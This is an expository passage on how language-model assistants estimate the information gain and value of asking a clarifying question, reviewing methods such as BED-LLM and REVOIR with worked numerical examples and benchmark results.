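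The estimate also doesn't quite match how BED-LLM uses the answer. If the user says "comic", the rules of probability give the four hypotheses weights of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. That leaves 1.47 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.53 bits, as predicted. But BED-LLM's filter deletes the last two hypotheses, because each gives "comic" a probability of 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2. It then weights the first two equally, which leaves 1 bit, less uncertainty than the answer justifies. The filter will also reject any new hypothesis that makes "comic" an unlikely reply, so a user who picked the wrong option by mistake would have trouble getting back to a solemn speech.

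### Assuming that every answer is certain

Some methods assume that answers contain no noise. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) samples possible solutions to the user's request instead of descriptions of the user. If someone asks for a function that searches a list, the samples are different versions of the function. The model proposes questions and works out the answer to each question for each version, assuming there is exactly one correct answer. EIG then equals the entropy of the answers, and among questions with the same number of possible answers, the best one splits the samples into equal groups.

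This assumption is reasonable for programs, because whether a function returns an item's position or just "true" is a fact about the function. Kobalczyk and colleagues also limit their questions to requirements that a solution either meets or doesn't, and leave aside what a user might prefer among solutions that meet them all. They acknowledge that people sometimes answer incorrectly or say "I don't know", but do not model this.

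The same assumption fails for "Do you like surprises?" The model has to give a definite yes or no for each of the four speech hypotheses, although each answer is a coin toss. The answers split two against two with probability 3/8, for a score of 1 bit, and three to one with probability 1/2, for a score of 0.81 bits. They all agree with probability 1/8, for a score of 0. On average, the question scores 0.78 bits when it should score 0. More samples make this worse, because the split gets closer to even and the score approaches 1 bit.

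Another version of the error keeps the probabilities but drops the second sum from the estimator, which treats all questions as equally noisy. Both questions in the table would then score 1 bit. Choudhury and colleagues point out that dropping the sum saves almost no computation, because the program already has every number in it.

In one illustration, the assistant is trying to identify a man born in the twentieth century. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has an answer entropy of 0.89 bits, and asking whether he is European has 0.97, so the two questions look about equally good. But even someone who knew who the man was would usually have to guess the answer to the music question. Subtracting the uncertainty that remains when the man's identity is known leaves 0.01 bits for the music question and 0.80 for the one about Europe. This problem is probably more serious for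 matters of taste than for guessing games, since people often have no settled answer about what they like.

### Preferences first or answers first

A language model can supply the probabilities by proposing preferences and predicting the answers that follow from each, as in BED-LLM, or by predicting the user's answer and then inferring preferences from it. In probability theory, both routes lead to the same joint distribution of preferences and answers, but with language models they don't. For example, a model might propose two comic and two solemn hypotheses, which gives "comic" a probability of 50%, yet say 80% when asked directly how the user would reply. The system's designer has to decide which set of probabilities to trust.

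Each route requires samples of one quantity and full probabilities for the other. Language models are good at sampling complicated things, such as paragraphs about a person's taste. Their probabilities for whole paragraphs are a poor measure of uncertainty, because "keep it light" and "nothing too heavy" count as different outcomes, just as "funny" and "humorous" do, and the problem recurs for every phrase in the paragraph. A multiple-choice answer avoids this problem because it is just one of five letters. Choudhury and colleagues therefore recommend sampling the complicated quantity first and measuring entropy over the simple one. With free-text preferences and multiple-choice answers, that means sampling preferences and predicting answers from them.

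Sometimes the user's answer is more complicated than the preference it reveals. If an assistant has three finished drafts and the user is about to type a comment on them, it makes more sense to ask the model which draft the user wants given each possible comment. Starting with answers can also suit scientific work, where researchers may have a simulator that predicts experimental results better than a language model could.

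Starting with preferences also lets the designer adjust the belief about them directly, as BED-LLM does with its diversity prompt, filter and equal weights. If the model starts with answers, the belief about preferences exists only as an average over the predicted answers. It can then change depending on which question the assistant is considering, before the user has said anything.

### Twenty Questions

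Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on the guessing game Twenty Questions, in which one language model knew the hidden item and another tried to identify it. The items were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 "things", which included clothing, professions and mythical creatures. The questioner knew the category but never saw the list. At each turn it aimed for at least 15 hypotheses and compared 15 questions.

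BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask good questions. The rate more than doubled in over half the set-ups and never fell. Rainforth's slides give the final success rates for six models, including results for variants of the method that each change one component. In the averages below, which weight all 18 combinations of model and category equally, the gap between BED-LLM and plain prompting is slightly larger, at 40 points.

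| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 71% |
| Leaves out the noise term | 58% |
| Assumes one certain answer per hypothesis | 55% |
| Infers hypotheses from answers | 42% |
| Prompts the model to reason before asking | 40% |
| Lets the model pick from the candidate questions | 39% |
| Prompts the model to ask | 30% |
| Calculates EIG without filtering the hypotheses | 27% |

In the last row, the full EIG calculation without the filter did slightly worse than no calculation at all. A model that still considers items the answers have ruled out will keep choosing questions to separate them. Good hypotheses weren't enough on their own either. When the model used its own judgement to choose the most informative of the same candidate questions, it won 39% of games, compared with 71% when the program did the arithmetic.

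The noise term added 13 points, even in a game where most questions have a clear answer. It also seems to have made the method more robust. When Choudhury and colleagues used different models for the questioner and the answerer, which made the questioner's predictions of the replies less accurate, BED-LLM kept its lead, while the version without the noise term often did only about as well as plain prompting.

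BED-LLM beat prompting by an average of 50 points for animals and 46 for celebrities, but only 25 for things, the broadest category. This may be partly because 20 questions are too few to identify an arbitrary thing. It may also be harder for a model to write 15 hypotheses that represent such a mixed category well, and users' preferences are presumably more like "things" than like animals in this respect.

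To predict an answer, BED-LLM gives the model only the hypothesis and the question. In another comparison, adding the earlier conversation lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 combinations, by as much as 14 points. If the hypothesis is "otter", nothing the answerer said earlier should help to predict whether it swims. Choudhury and colleagues recommend including the conversation when the hypothesis doesn't contain everything relevant, which is likely to be true of a paragraph about someone's taste. The result for games may therefore not carry over to preferences.

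Limiting the questioner to closed questions may also make it less successful. In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) had models identify a hidden physical object in up to 50 questions. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 32% of games when it could ask only yes/no questions and in 39% when it could ask anything, though 94% of the questions it then asked were still closed. Requiring open-ended questions raised its success rate to 97%.

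They measured how informative each question was only after it had been answered. For example, if the answerer said that the object was shiny and metallic, another model scored the properties this implied, such as "metal" and "steel", and a program calculated how much the new scores shifted its belief. Games in which this measure was one standard deviation higher were 43% shorter. To choose between open-ended questions in advance, an assistant would need to average over replies that nobody has listed, and BED-LLM offers no way to do that.

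### Film tastes

The second test of BED-LLM comes closer to the problem of preferences that can't be listed. Choudhury and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model turn the film ratings of 200 people in the MovieLens database into paragraphs, each describing one person's taste. A user simulator, a language model instructed to answer as the person described, then replied to five multiple-choice questions that always included the option "none of the above". At each turn, the questioner aimed for at least five hypotheses, each a paragraph describing tastes the user might have, and compared eight candidate questions.

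After each reply, the questioner recommended ten films. The model that had played the user scored each film from 1 to 5 on how well it suited the hidden paragraph.

BED-LLM was ahead of the alternatives by the third question with every model tested, but its lead was smaller than in Twenty Questions. Leaving out the noise term gave about the same results as plain prompting. Choudhury and colleagues published the ratings only as graphs, so the exact gains are unavailable. For the two pairings in which different models asked and answered, the graphs run from 3.2 to 4.8, a range that includes both the benefit of asking any questions and the differences between methods.

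One would expect a smaller lead, because a guess in Twenty Questions is either right or wrong, while a popular thriller might score 4 with half of all users. Making ten recommendations also lets the assistant hedge across different tastes. Some of the sampled paragraphs may also have distinguished poorly between users. One that Rainforth reproduces describes a fan of fast-paced thrillers who dislikes "predictable plotlines, poorly developed heroes, and lack of originality", as most people who watch films would.

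The filter is also less decisive here. If a paragraph gives no hint about how its user would answer, the model may assign about 0.2 to each of the five options. The threshold is also 0.2, so a small fluctuation could determine whether the hypothesis stays. With only five or so hypotheses, losing one removes about a fifth of them.

The test shows that the procedure can run without a list of tastes, and that its choice of questions can improve a result that someone cares about. It is much weaker evidence about coverage, because the hidden preferences were unusually easy to cover. A language model wrote each of them in five to seven sentences, following instructions to describe what the user liked, disliked and felt neutral about, and the questioner sampled paragraphs of much the same kind. A real viewer might care about something that no such paragraph would mention, such as whether the film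 will upset a child in the next room. Nobody checked the recommendations against the original ratings, the only part of the test that came from people.

Poor coverage might also do less damage in this test than in others. The questioner used the sampled paragraphs only to choose what to ask, and recommended films based on the conversation. A user whose taste was missing from the sample would therefore get less useful questions, but could still get good films. An assistant that estimates VoI relies on the sampled hypotheses more heavily, because it has to judge possible outputs against them. It may also have to write the output, such as a speech, rather than choose an existing film.

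### Other ways to use a language model

BED-LLM builds on several earlier methods. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) chose questions about users' preferences by how much each would reduce entropy. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) added planning over several turns. According to Choudhury and colleagues, both methods assumed one fixed set of hypotheses for the whole conversation. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa and colleagues, 2024) used the language model to identify relevant features and phrase the questions, and a conventional statistical model to handle the probabilities. Kobalczyk and colleagues replaced the fixed set with new solutions sampled at every turn, and BED-LLM combined new samples with the noise term.

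In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) represent a user by predicted answers instead of hypotheses. They train a model on data from other people to predict how a person will answer further questions, then choose the question whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty in those predictions. This method can't be used without that training data. BED-LLM's estimate covers only the next question. *CA-BED* extends the approach to plan over several turns and allows for ambiguous or incomplete replies.

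In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) estimate uncertainty from finished answers. They send a request such as "Give me some gift ideas" to several different language models, group the responses by meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. If five models wrote the retirement speech and four of the speeches were comic, the entropy would be 0.72 bits. To score a clarifying question, they simulate one user's reply, have the same models respond again with that reply included, and measure how far the entropy falls.

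The entropy measures disagreement between models, which can differ from uncertainty about the user. If all five models wrote a comic speech by default, the entropy would be 0 even if many users wanted a solemn one. Yang and colleagues partly guard against this by having one more model judge whether the request lacks essential information, and another resolve any conflict between that judgement and the entropy.

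The score also isn't an expected gain, because it depends on a single simulated reply instead of an average over the possible replies. An informative question can score badly if the simulated reply happens to increase uncertainty, as the news that the managing director was coming did, and a mediocre question can score well if the reply is unusually helpful. Yang and colleagues run these calculations only to produce training data that teaches a single model when to ask and what to ask about, so any question that wins because of a lucky reply becomes a training example.

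## How is a question's value to the finished work estimated?

BED-LLM can choose a question without considering what the assistant will produce. To estimate VoI, an assistant also has to predict what it would write after each possible answer and how well that would suit the user. REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues released in September 2026, makes these predictions in ordinary language. Dong and colleagues started from ready-made lists of candidates, but in REVOIR a language model writes the preference hypotheses, questions, simulated replies and drafts, and then judges the drafts.

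### One turn of REVOIR

The settings below are the ones that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used for ambiguous factual questions, their first test.

At each turn, the model writes up to five hypotheses about what the user wants. Its prompt includes the conversation and the previous hypotheses with their weights, so it can keep, refine or drop those hypotheses. The prompt also includes an instruction to merge two hypotheses if the same answer would satisfy both. This should combine synonyms such as "funny" and "humorous", as well as hypotheses that differ in meaning but wouldn't change the output.

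The model then rates each hypothesis from 0 to 10 for its consistency with everything the user has said. The program scales the ratings to add up to 1 and treats the results as the assistant's belief, so ratings of 9, 9, 1 and 1 become 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use ratings because a model's own probability for a sentence can depend on the sentence's length or typing errors. But ratings needn't behave like probabilities, and they measure only consistency, so a common taste and a rare one get the same weight if they fit the conversation equally well.

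Next, the model writes a draft based on the weighted hypotheses. A judge, which is the same model with a different prompt, scores the draft against each hypothesis. The weighted average of these scores is the estimated value of acting now.

To find out whether asking would be better, the model proposes five questions. It answers each question as a user with each of the five sets of preferences would, which makes 25 simulated replies. After each one, the program updates the belief, the model writes a new draft, and the judge scores it. A question's value is the average score across its five replies, minus a penalty for reading the question and writing the reply. If the best question has a higher value than acting now, the assistant asks it and repeats the procedure after the real reply.

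The ratings determine how much a simulated reply counts, so simulating only one reply per hypothesis doesn't have to repeat the mistake of treating answers as certain. For example, a yes to "Do you like surprises?" should leave both the belief and the score unchanged.

### Two drafts of the speech

Suppose the model has written the same four hypotheses about the retirement speech as before and assigns them equal probability. For simplicity, assume the assistant can write only two speeches, one comic and one solemn. The judge scores each speech from 0 to 1.

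| Preference hypothesis | Comic draft | Solemn draft | Chance of answering "comic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry wit about office life | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Affectionate teasing | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| A dignified account of the career | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A sincere thank-you | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | 0.525 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Without asking, the assistant should write the solemn speech, for an expected score of 0.60.

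If it asks "Comic or solemn?" and the user says "comic", the four probabilities become 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. The comic speech now has an expected score of

0.45 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.745

If the user says "solemn", the probabilities are reversed and the solemn speech has an expected score of 0.80. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected score after asking is 0.7725. The question is worth 0.7725 − 0.60 = 0.1725. A perfectly reliable answer about tone would raise the expected score to 0.825, so the one-in-ten chance of a misleading reply lowers the question's value by 0.0525.

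Suppose the question is instead "Should it be mostly about the work or about the person?" Users who want dry wit about the office or an account of the career answer "the work" with probability 0.9, and the other two kinds of user do so with probability 0.1. This question has the same EIG as the tone question, 0.53 bits. But the solemn draft remains the better one after either answer, with expected scores of 0.56 and 0.64. These average 0.60, the same as without asking, so the question is worth nothing.

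That result depends on having only two drafts. After hearing "the person", a real assistant could write a different solemn speech, with less about the career and more about the colleague. If such changes raised the score by 0.05 on average, the question would be worth 0.05. REVOIR can count this benefit because it writes a new draft after each simulated reply.

### Luck and overreaction

The guarantee that free information cannot hurt assumes a fixed set of drafts. If the model writes a new draft after a simulated reply, a question can look bad because the new speech happened to be poor, or look good because the first speech was poor.

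Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a limit on the expected loss from unlucky drafts. Suppose the assistant writes K drafts after an answer and picks the best. If scores span a range of D, and each draft has a probability of at most δ of falling more than ε short of the best possible score, the average shortfall is at most

ε + (D − ε)δᴷ

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and each draft has an even chance of coming within 0.05 of the best possible score. The best draft then falls short of that score by at most 0.525 on average with one draft, and 0.08 with five. Asking is sure to help on average if the answer raises the best possible score by more than this maximum shortfall. A question that raises it by about 0.17 is therefore sure to help on average with five drafts, but there is no such guarantee with one. These are worst cases, and a single draft may do much better in practice, but the test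 on ambiguous questions used only one draft.

The ratings can also make a useless question look valuable if they make the updated belief too confident, because REVOIR scores each new draft under that belief. Suppose the user's reply to "Do you like surprises?" gives no information about the tone they want, but the ratings come out as 9, 9, 1 and 1 whatever the reply. The assistant would switch to the comic speech and expect it to score 0.745, an apparent gain of 0.145. The comic speech would actually average 0.525, which is worse than the solemn speech the assistant would have written without asking.

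One check would be to score each new draft against the hypothesis that produced the simulated reply. In this example, that gives 0.525, which reveals the mistake. If the updates are correct and the simulated replies come in the right proportions, both calculations give the same result, 0.7725 for the tone question.

### Corrections as information

When users can send back a draft, the assistant can also learn what they want by writing first. Suppose any user who gets the wrong tone says so, one correction is enough to fix it, and only the final speech is scored. If the assistant writes the solemn speech first, half of the users will correct it. If it asks about tone first, every user has to answer a question and one in ten still has to correct the speech. The expected score is 0.825 either way. Asking replaces 0.4 corrections per user with one question, so it is worthwhile only if answering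 a question is less than 40% as much trouble for the user as making a correction.

To save computation, REVOIR doesn't check which simulated users would reject the draft. It uses

value of acting ≈ score of first draft + (1 − largest weight) × (score after correction − cost of correction)

With four equally likely hypotheses, the largest weight is 0.25, so the formula gives a 75% chance of a correction when the true chance is 50%. Ignoring the cost, the value it gives for acting is 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.825 = 1.22, although no speech can score more than 1. The formula includes the first draft's score even for users who reject that draft. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues justify this by arguing that a draft scores close to 0 for anyone who would correct it, but here the rejected drafts score 0.3 and 0.4.

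The value of asking includes a similar term for corrections after the answer, so most of the excess cancels out. Before subtracting any penalty for asking, its value is 1.23. Its advantage over acting has fallen from 0.17 to 0.01, close to the exact figure of 0. The shortcut gives a sensible decision here, but its values can't be used to predict quality.

### Ambiguous questions

For their first test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used 2,000 questions from *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). Each question has several correct answers, depending on what the user means. For example, a user who asks when the United States left the gold standard could mean the end of domestic convertibility (1933), of the legal requirement for gold reserves (1968) or of international convertibility (1971). GPT-4o drafted the possible meanings and answers from Wikipedia passages, and human annotators checked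 them and sent some back for revision.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues kept 200 of the questions, with 380 intended meanings, for the final test. A user simulator was given the intended meaning and answered up to ten clarifying questions. Another model then scored the assistant's answer from 0 to 1 against the reference answer. Messages carried no penalty up to a word limit, typically 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, and an increasing penalty beyond it.

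The most informative comparison is with REIGN, a version of REVOIR that uses the same hypotheses, simulated replies and prompts but replaces the judge's score with a measure of how concentrated the belief is. It therefore selects for low uncertainty instead of good drafts. Another version keeps asking until entropy falls below a threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, these two alternatives asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR for similar correctness.

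The researchers published exact results for Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The table includes two of the seven word limits they tried. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to write out its reasoning before each action.

| Method (word limits) | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions plus corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR (100/50) | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
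| REVOIR (200/100) | 4.0 | 0.544 | 3.1 | 0.562 |
| REIGN (100/50) | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REIGN (200/100) | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

The differences look small partly because the usable range is narrow. The model scored only 0.619 when given the reference answer and asked to rephrase it, so clarification could be expected to add about 0.12. REVOIR's best setting without corrections added 0.058.

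REVOIR's lead over ReAct is much less clear here than its lead over REIGN. With about four questions each, REVOIR scored 0.544 and ReAct scored 0.541. The gap was wider with larger models, because ReAct asked very little with GPT-5.4-mini, which made its answers less correct. It asked even less when given more time to reason. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer instead of considering whether to ask.

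When a penalty for each question was subtracted from the methods' scores, REVOIR did best at every penalty above 0.008. With no penalty, the best method generated 20 ReAct responses at each step, took a majority vote on whether to ask, and chose the best response from the winning side. It scored 0.564 but used more than three times as much text as any REVOIR setting.

When the simulated user could correct answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions in advance. At the 200/100 limits, the total number of questions and corrections fell from 4.0 to 3.1. The researchers say that only REVOIR reduced the total in this way, at six of the seven word limits. At the lowest limits, the total rose from 1.9 to 2.2. REIGN reached the highest score with corrections, 0.577 against REVOIR's best of 0.569, but needed nearly twice as many messages from the user.

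Counting a question and a correction as equal effort is reasonable for short factual answers. For a long speech or a research report, the user may have to read the whole draft to find what's wrong with it, so a correction could take much more effort than answering a question.

The value of asking a question depends on what else the assistant can do. For example, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering at once, with some reasoning, than by using any of the methods that ask questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring rules did not penalise answers to other meanings of the question, so the model could cover several possibilities without asking which was meant. This approach is less suited to a speech, because one that was half humorous and half solemn would probably not satisfy a user who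 wanted either.

### Checks with people

The user simulator and the scoring model both needed checking. To check the simulator, nine people from the researchers' university read logged conversations along with the user's intended meaning, and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases, including 64 of its 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections. The simulator seems to be stricter than people, although some of the answers it rejected did conflict with the intended meaning. A simulator that rejects too many answers would exaggerate how often users send corrections.

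The annotators also compared pairs of answers. They saw no difference in quality in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, the scoring model agreed with their preference 41 times, or 72% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

These checks apply to the model that marked the final answers, which was given the reference answer. During a conversation, REVOIR relies on a judge that is given only a hypothesis and a draft. People's agreement with the marking model doesn't establish that this judge can accurately estimate how much a question will improve the result.

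In another test, one in five of the simulator's replies was uncooperative, such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR's model of the user did not account for such replies, but REVOIR still had the highest correctness with both Llama models when the first answer was final.

### Making breakfast

The second test, from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), used longer tasks in a text simulation of a house, where an assistant prepares breakfast for one of 16 fictional users. Each user has 10 to 19 hidden preferences, such as pouring cereal before milk or drinking coffee iced, and about 5.5 of them apply to a typical task. A short program checks each preference against what the assistant did. The score is the share of applicable preferences satisfied. If the assistant fails to make a dish, every preference about that dish counts as unsatisfied.

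Patel and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 70B model with a method called Reflection-DPO. A second copy of the model was given the user's preferences and produced the correct action at each step. When the first copy chose a different action, it generated a question, which became a training example if asking it made the correct action sufficiently more probable. The training did not penalise questions.

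Nguyen-Hien and colleagues applied REVOIR to the same tasks with the same model and no training. To estimate a question's value, the model simulates a reply, writes a complete plan, predicts the state of the kitchen after the plan, and judges which preferences that state would satisfy. The results below separate new users from those whose profiles were available for training or as examples.

| Method | Questions | Satisfied, known users | Satisfied, new users |
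|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Prompted model, free to ask | 2.3 | 34.7% | 34.3% |
| Reflection-DPO | about 10 | 44.1% | 42.9% |
| Asks before every action | 22 | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| REVOIR without examples | about 2 | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| REVOIR with example profiles | about 2 | 58.8% | 56.0% |
| Knows the preferences | 0 | 65.5% | 65.5% |

REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than Reflection-DPO with about a fifth as many questions. Two questions could reveal a lot about a user's preferences because the prompt called for open-ended questions, whose answers can cover several preferences at once.

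The 58.8% is somewhat inflated because the examples in the prompt included the full profile of the user being served. The 56.0% for new users is a fairer figure, although the examples would also have shown the model the kinds of preferences the benchmark contains. Without examples, REVOIR still did better than Reflection-DPO.

How much of this came from calculating VoI is less clear. The results in the table come from a version that tracked each preference separately. When REVOIR tracked whole profiles without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as the prompted model. The researchers also don't report results for a version of REVOIR that asks no questions. The plan was based on a list of 16 possible preferences with probabilities, and writing such a list may improve a breakfast before the user answers any questions.

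### How open-ended were the tasks?

In both tests, the assistant could word a factual answer any way it liked or choose from nearly 60,000 valid actions at each step in the kitchen. But each meaning of an ambiguous question has a reference answer, and each breakfast preference, such as cheese on the eggs, has a program to check it. This makes the results much easier to check than whether a speech is warm enough.

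REVOIR chose questions without using the reference answers or the checking programs, so it could run on a retirement speech without major changes. But the tests can't show that its judge would score speeches as the user would. With a poor judge, REVOIR would favour questions that lead to speeches the user doesn't want.

Some open-ended conversations have no planned output, so REVOIR would have no draft to score. For example, someone might interview the retiring colleague's friends for good stories before deciding whether to write a speech, make a film or just remember the stories. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out that the usual VoI framework doesn't directly cover information worth pursuing without a specified decision.

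Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their one-step estimate is short-sighted, so REVOIR can miss questions that are useful only in combination, like the pair about singing and teasing. REVOIR also can't properly mix questions with work in progress. In the breakfast test, it had to finish asking questions before it started cooking, but a person writing a long report might discover halfway through that they need to know something else. They haven't yet tried REVOIR with real users.

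## How far can estimates from a few sampled preferences be trusted?

REVOIR values questions using five preference hypotheses, and BED-LLM aimed for at least five in its film test. Estimates from so few can go wrong in three ways. The sample may be unrepresentative by chance. It may leave out what the user wants because the language model seldom or never generates it. Even if the hypotheses are good, the assistant may mispredict what such users would say or which drafts they would like. Drawing more hypotheses from the same model helps only with the first problem.

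### Bad luck in the draw

In the original version of the retirement speech, four users in five want a comic speech and the tone question is worth 0.2. Suppose the assistant doesn't know that split and draws five hypotheses at random from a model that reproduces it exactly. About a third of the time, all five are comic and the question looks worthless. About two-fifths of the time, four are comic and the estimate is right. In most other cases, the sample splits three to two and the question looks worth 0.4. With 20 hypotheses, the chance that all of them are comic falls to about 1%.

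EIG estimates vary in the same way, and they are also too low on average. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) proves that applying a curved function to a sample average biases the result, and the entropy formula is curved. The tone question gained 0.53 bits with two comic and two solemn hypotheses. If users were evenly split and the four hypotheses were drawn independently, the estimate would average only 0.41 bits, because an even split gives the highest estimate and some samples would be lopsided. With 20 draws, it would average 0.51 bits.

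Adding samples reduces the error faster for multiple-choice questions than for questions with typed replies. With multiple choice, the program can sum over every possible answer, so BED-LLM's estimator, which Rainforth and colleagues derived, needs only four times as many hypotheses to halve the typical error. A typed reply needs two layers of sampling, known as nested Monte Carlo. The program samples replies, and for each one it averages over a further sample of hypotheses to estimate how probable that reply was. Halving the typical error then takes about eight times as many samples if the function applied to the inner average is smooth. If the function has corners, as the maximum in the VoI formula does, the general guarantee requires 16 times as many.

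Both the inner and outer samples have to grow for the estimate to converge to the correct value. When Rainforth and colleagues enlarged only the outer sample, the estimate converged to the wrong value. For the same reason, simulating a hundred replies to each question with only five hypotheses would not correct REVOIR's estimates.

### Preferences the model seldom writes

If the model produces a preference 5% of the time, five independent draws will miss it with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, and twenty will miss it with probability 0.36.

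| How often the model writes the preference | Missing from 5 draws | Missing from 20 | Missing from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

A lemma in McAllester and Stratos (2018), *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, shows that N samples miss an outcome with probability 1/N or less at least a quarter of the time. So an assistant can't count on 20 samples to include a taste that one user in 20 has, even if the model generates every taste at exactly the right rate.

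The last row shows a preference that the model writes much less often than users hold it. Suppose 5% of users want a string of tributes from colleagues, but the model writes that preference only 0.1% of the time. The assistant would need about 700 draws for an even chance of seeing it once. Even then, its weight would be about 1/700 instead of 1/20, which is too small to make any question about it worth asking. Drawing more samples therefore helps mainly with preferences that the model writes reasonably often.

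Language models' rates can be very far off. Choudhury and colleagues asked a model for separate guesses at a mystery person, instructing it to brainstorm a varied pool and avoid defaulting to the most famous names. The guesses were still concentrated on a few people. At the rate in Rainforth's example, a sample of five would typically include van Gogh two or three times.

Hypotheses that contradict the conversation also take up places in the sample. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks in its list of 15 even after the conversation had established that the mystery person was male and associated with civil rights. Without the filter that removes such hypotheses, the model's success rate in the animal game fell from 88% to 18%.

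These failures are easy to spot because everyone knows that Rosa Parks was a woman. Nobody has a list of what people want from retirement speeches, so it is much harder to tell whether the five preferences a model suggests are the five most common or five versions of one.

### A ceiling on measured information

With N equally weighted hypotheses, the assistant's belief has an entropy of log₂ N bits, and the estimated information gain from any question cannot exceed that. The limit is 2.3 bits for five hypotheses and 3.9 bits for 15.

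An estimate from five hypotheses can't exceed 2.3 bits. This hardly matters for a single multiple-choice question with five options, since the answer can't convey more than that anyway, but it can make the estimate for an open question too low. A typed reply that would pick out one of 64 equally likely kinds of speech, for example, provides 6 bits. The limit also applies to a whole conversation if the assistant never replaces its hypotheses. Once it has settled on one of the five, it calculates that there is nothing left to learn, although it may only have found the best of five poor descriptions. BED-LLM and REVOIR reduce this problem by revising the list of hypotheses at every turn.

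A small sample affects the estimated value of information (VoI) less. Suppose five equally likely hypotheses each need a different draft, with a utility of 1 for the right draft and 0 for the others. Acting now has an expected utility of 0.2 and acting on full information has an expected utility of 1, so the estimated VoI can reach 0.8.

A better formula wouldn't remove the problem entirely. McAllester and Stratos consider methods that take N pairs of values, such as users' preferences and answers, and return a lower bound on the mutual information between them. The bound must hold at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the pairs came from. They prove that with 50 or more samples, any such method will return at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so the limit for 50 samples is 18.5 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take roughly 90 trillion samples.

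The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose 50 sampled descriptions of users are all different. They might come from an unlimited variety of users, but 50 draws from a pool of just 10,000 equally likely descriptions would also all be different 88% of the time, and that pool has an entropy of only 13.3 bits. A lower bound on entropy that must hold for every possible source therefore can't exceed 13.3 bits when all 50 descriptions are different.

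This limit matters when someone wants a guarantee about a large amount of information, such as everything a long interview reveals about a person's taste. It doesn't affect a multiple-choice question that can convey two or three bits in practice. McAllester and Stratos add that stronger assumptions about the distribution may avoid the limit, and that estimates without a guarantee can still be useful.

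### When the assistant misreads the user

In the example with two drafts, the assistant assumed that 90% of users who want a comic speech answer "comic", and it valued the tone question at 0.1725. If only 60% do, because the rest say something like "dignified, but with jokes" and the assistant classifies that as solemn, asking raises the average score by only 0.105. Sampling a thousand hypotheses with the 90% assumption unchanged would still give 0.1725, and the larger sample would make the wrong figure look more precise.

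Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a mild form of this error with the simulated user who sometimes says "Just go with your best guess". Using the smaller Llama model, they raised the share of such replies from 20% to as much as 90%. REVOIR and REIGN continued to perform well, while the ReAct methods gave visibly worse answers. This is encouraging, but such a reply only wastes a question, because it favours no hypothesis over another. A misread reply can lead the assistant to choose the wrong draft.

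How well simulated users match real ones is a separate question. The researchers checked this with nine people, and the simulator agreed with them on 72 of 89 answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people were satisfied with 74 of the answers, so a simulator that accepted everything would have agreed with them slightly more often. The simulator rejected 8 of the 15 answers that people rejected.

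People don't always agree on this task either. Eight annotators judged the same ten conversations and were unanimous on only six. They judged on behalf of a user whose intention the researchers had written out for them, and they judged final answers, not the simulator's replies to questions. An assistant's VoI estimate depends on predicting those replies accurately, which this study didn't measure.

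### Picking the highest estimate

Even if estimates are right on average, the highest of several is usually too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, because high estimates tend to have favourable errors. If three options are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking option appears 0.85 better than it is, on average. The figure is about 2 with 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

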